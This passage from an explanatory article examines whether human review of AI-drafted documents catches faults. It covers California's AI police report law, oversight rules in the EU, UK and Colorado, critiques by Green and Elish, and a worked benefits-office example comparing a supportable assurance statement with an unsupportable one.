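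A separate California law, Senate Bill 524, covers AI-written police reports and has applied since January 2026. Each report must disclose that an officer used AI. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and record who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

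With this signature, the officer promises that the facts are true, whereas the default one in Axon's software has the officer vouch only that the report accurately reflects their own recollection. An officer can honestly sign the default statement and still be wrong about what happened, and signing the stronger one doesn't give them any more knowledge of the facts. But because the department keeps the first draft, an auditor can at least see what the officer corrected.

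| Law | What it requires of the review | Must anyone prove that it catches faults? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A capable person, for high-risk systems | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK equivalent | A capable person, if the decision is not to count as automated | No | In force |
| Colorado's law and rules | A capable person, with evidence of a genuine review to rebut the presumption | No | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
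| California's privacy rules | A capable person, if the decision is not to count as automated | No | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's police report law | A person who signs | No | In force |

The EU's rule on effective oversight could come to require more than a capable reviewer. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most demanding version of their definition also requires limiting the harm that reviewers introduce. To meet that standard, the benefits office would have to show that its caseworkers catch the 400 faulty letters and spoil far fewer sound ones.

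### The dispute over responsibility

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

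The benefits office could easily treat its caseworker this way. Of the 600 faulty letters that go out after one review, 300 contain faults that no reader could have seen, yet each has the caseworker's name on it. If the office responds to every complaint by looking up who signed the letter, half of its investigations will lead to someone who couldn't have seen the fault. Many of the other faults got through because managers gave the caseworker only 50 seconds to look for them.

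Reviewers may also get worse at catching faults over time. The World Economic Forum argues that people stay able to check work by doing it themselves, so a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. It recommends regular practice without AI. The article doesn't measure how fast such skills fade. Even if the caseworker's catch rate fell from 40% to 30%, the number of faulty letters sent would still drop from 600 to 350 if a better AI cut the prevalence of faults from 2% to 1%. The loss of skill would matter more if the remaining faults were the most harmful ones.

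Defenders of human review argue that staff know things the software doesn't, such as which local offices have closed. Staff can also refuse to send a draft. But caseworkers have little real power to refuse if holding back a letter makes them miss a target of 200 a day.

The defenders also argue that someone must answer to the person affected. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision and be able to bring an objection to someone who can change it. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, while one told that their record showed four months of relevant experience instead of the required twelve can check the record for errors. Thornhill also wants organisations to keep records, made at the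 time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered.

This last argument doesn't depend on the catch rate. If Ms Hart calls to say nobody asked for her payslips, a caseworker with her file and the authority to restore her payment can help her, even if the review caught nothing. But the caseworker doesn't have to be the person who approved the letter, so the need for someone to answer complaints doesn't justify blaming the reviewer for every fault.

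Whether review legitimises a bad system depends on what the office would do without it. Suppose caseworkers who write all 50,000 letters themselves make mistakes in 500 of them. With AI drafts, 1,000 letters contain mistakes and a single review catches 400, so 600 faulty letters go out. If the office adopted the AI only because managers believed review would make it safe, the public receives 100 more faulty letters than before. If the office would have adopted the AI anyway, review spares 400 people a faulty letter. Critics and defenders of review could therefore agree on the catch rate and still disagree about whether review does any good.

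Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the planned oversight works, before it adopts the system. The benefits office would have to compare the 600 faulty letters with the 500 its staff would have sent without AI. The managers who control the choice of software and the time allowed would also be responsible for those decisions.

### Two statements of assurance

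An organisation that publishes figures about its review should claim only what its records and tests can support. Here is a statement that the benefits office could make, using invented results for half a year:

> Between January and June, a caseworker approved each of the 25,000 AI-drafted letters we sent. To test this review, we planted errors in 200 drafts. Caseworkers caught 80 of them (40%), and we removed the other 120 before posting any letters. Auditors also compared 1,000 randomly chosen approved letters with the case files and found faults in 12. We estimate that between 150 and 520 of our letters contained a fault our auditors can find. They cannot find mistakes in the case files or unfair patterns across many letters. If you think your letter is wrong, you can call the decisions team, who can change the decision.

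And here is one that it could not support:

> A trained caseworker reviews every AI-drafted letter before we send it, so you can be sure our letters are accurate, fair and free of AI errors.

The second statement sounds more reassuring, and parts of it may be true. The office can prove that its caseworkers were trained and that one of them approved each letter. But neither fact shows that the letters are accurate, and caseworkers can't establish that the letters are fair by reading them one at a time.

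No realistic audit could show that the letters are free of errors. Even if auditors checked 1,000 letters and found nothing wrong, the true fault rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 150 letters a year.

The public can use the first statement to judge the risk, and other people can check its figures. It includes a range because 12 faults in a sample of 1,000 are consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 2.1%. It also includes a caveat about faults the auditors can't detect. If they can't detect half the faults in approved letters, as in the earlier example, the real number is about twice the estimate.

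A caseworker can sign "I compared the reason, the amount and the deadline with the case file" knowing it is true, and an auditor can open the same file to see whether the three details match. Signing "This letter is accurate" would also make the caseworker responsible for errors this comparison can't catch, such as directions to an office that has closed or a mistake caused by an incomplete case file.
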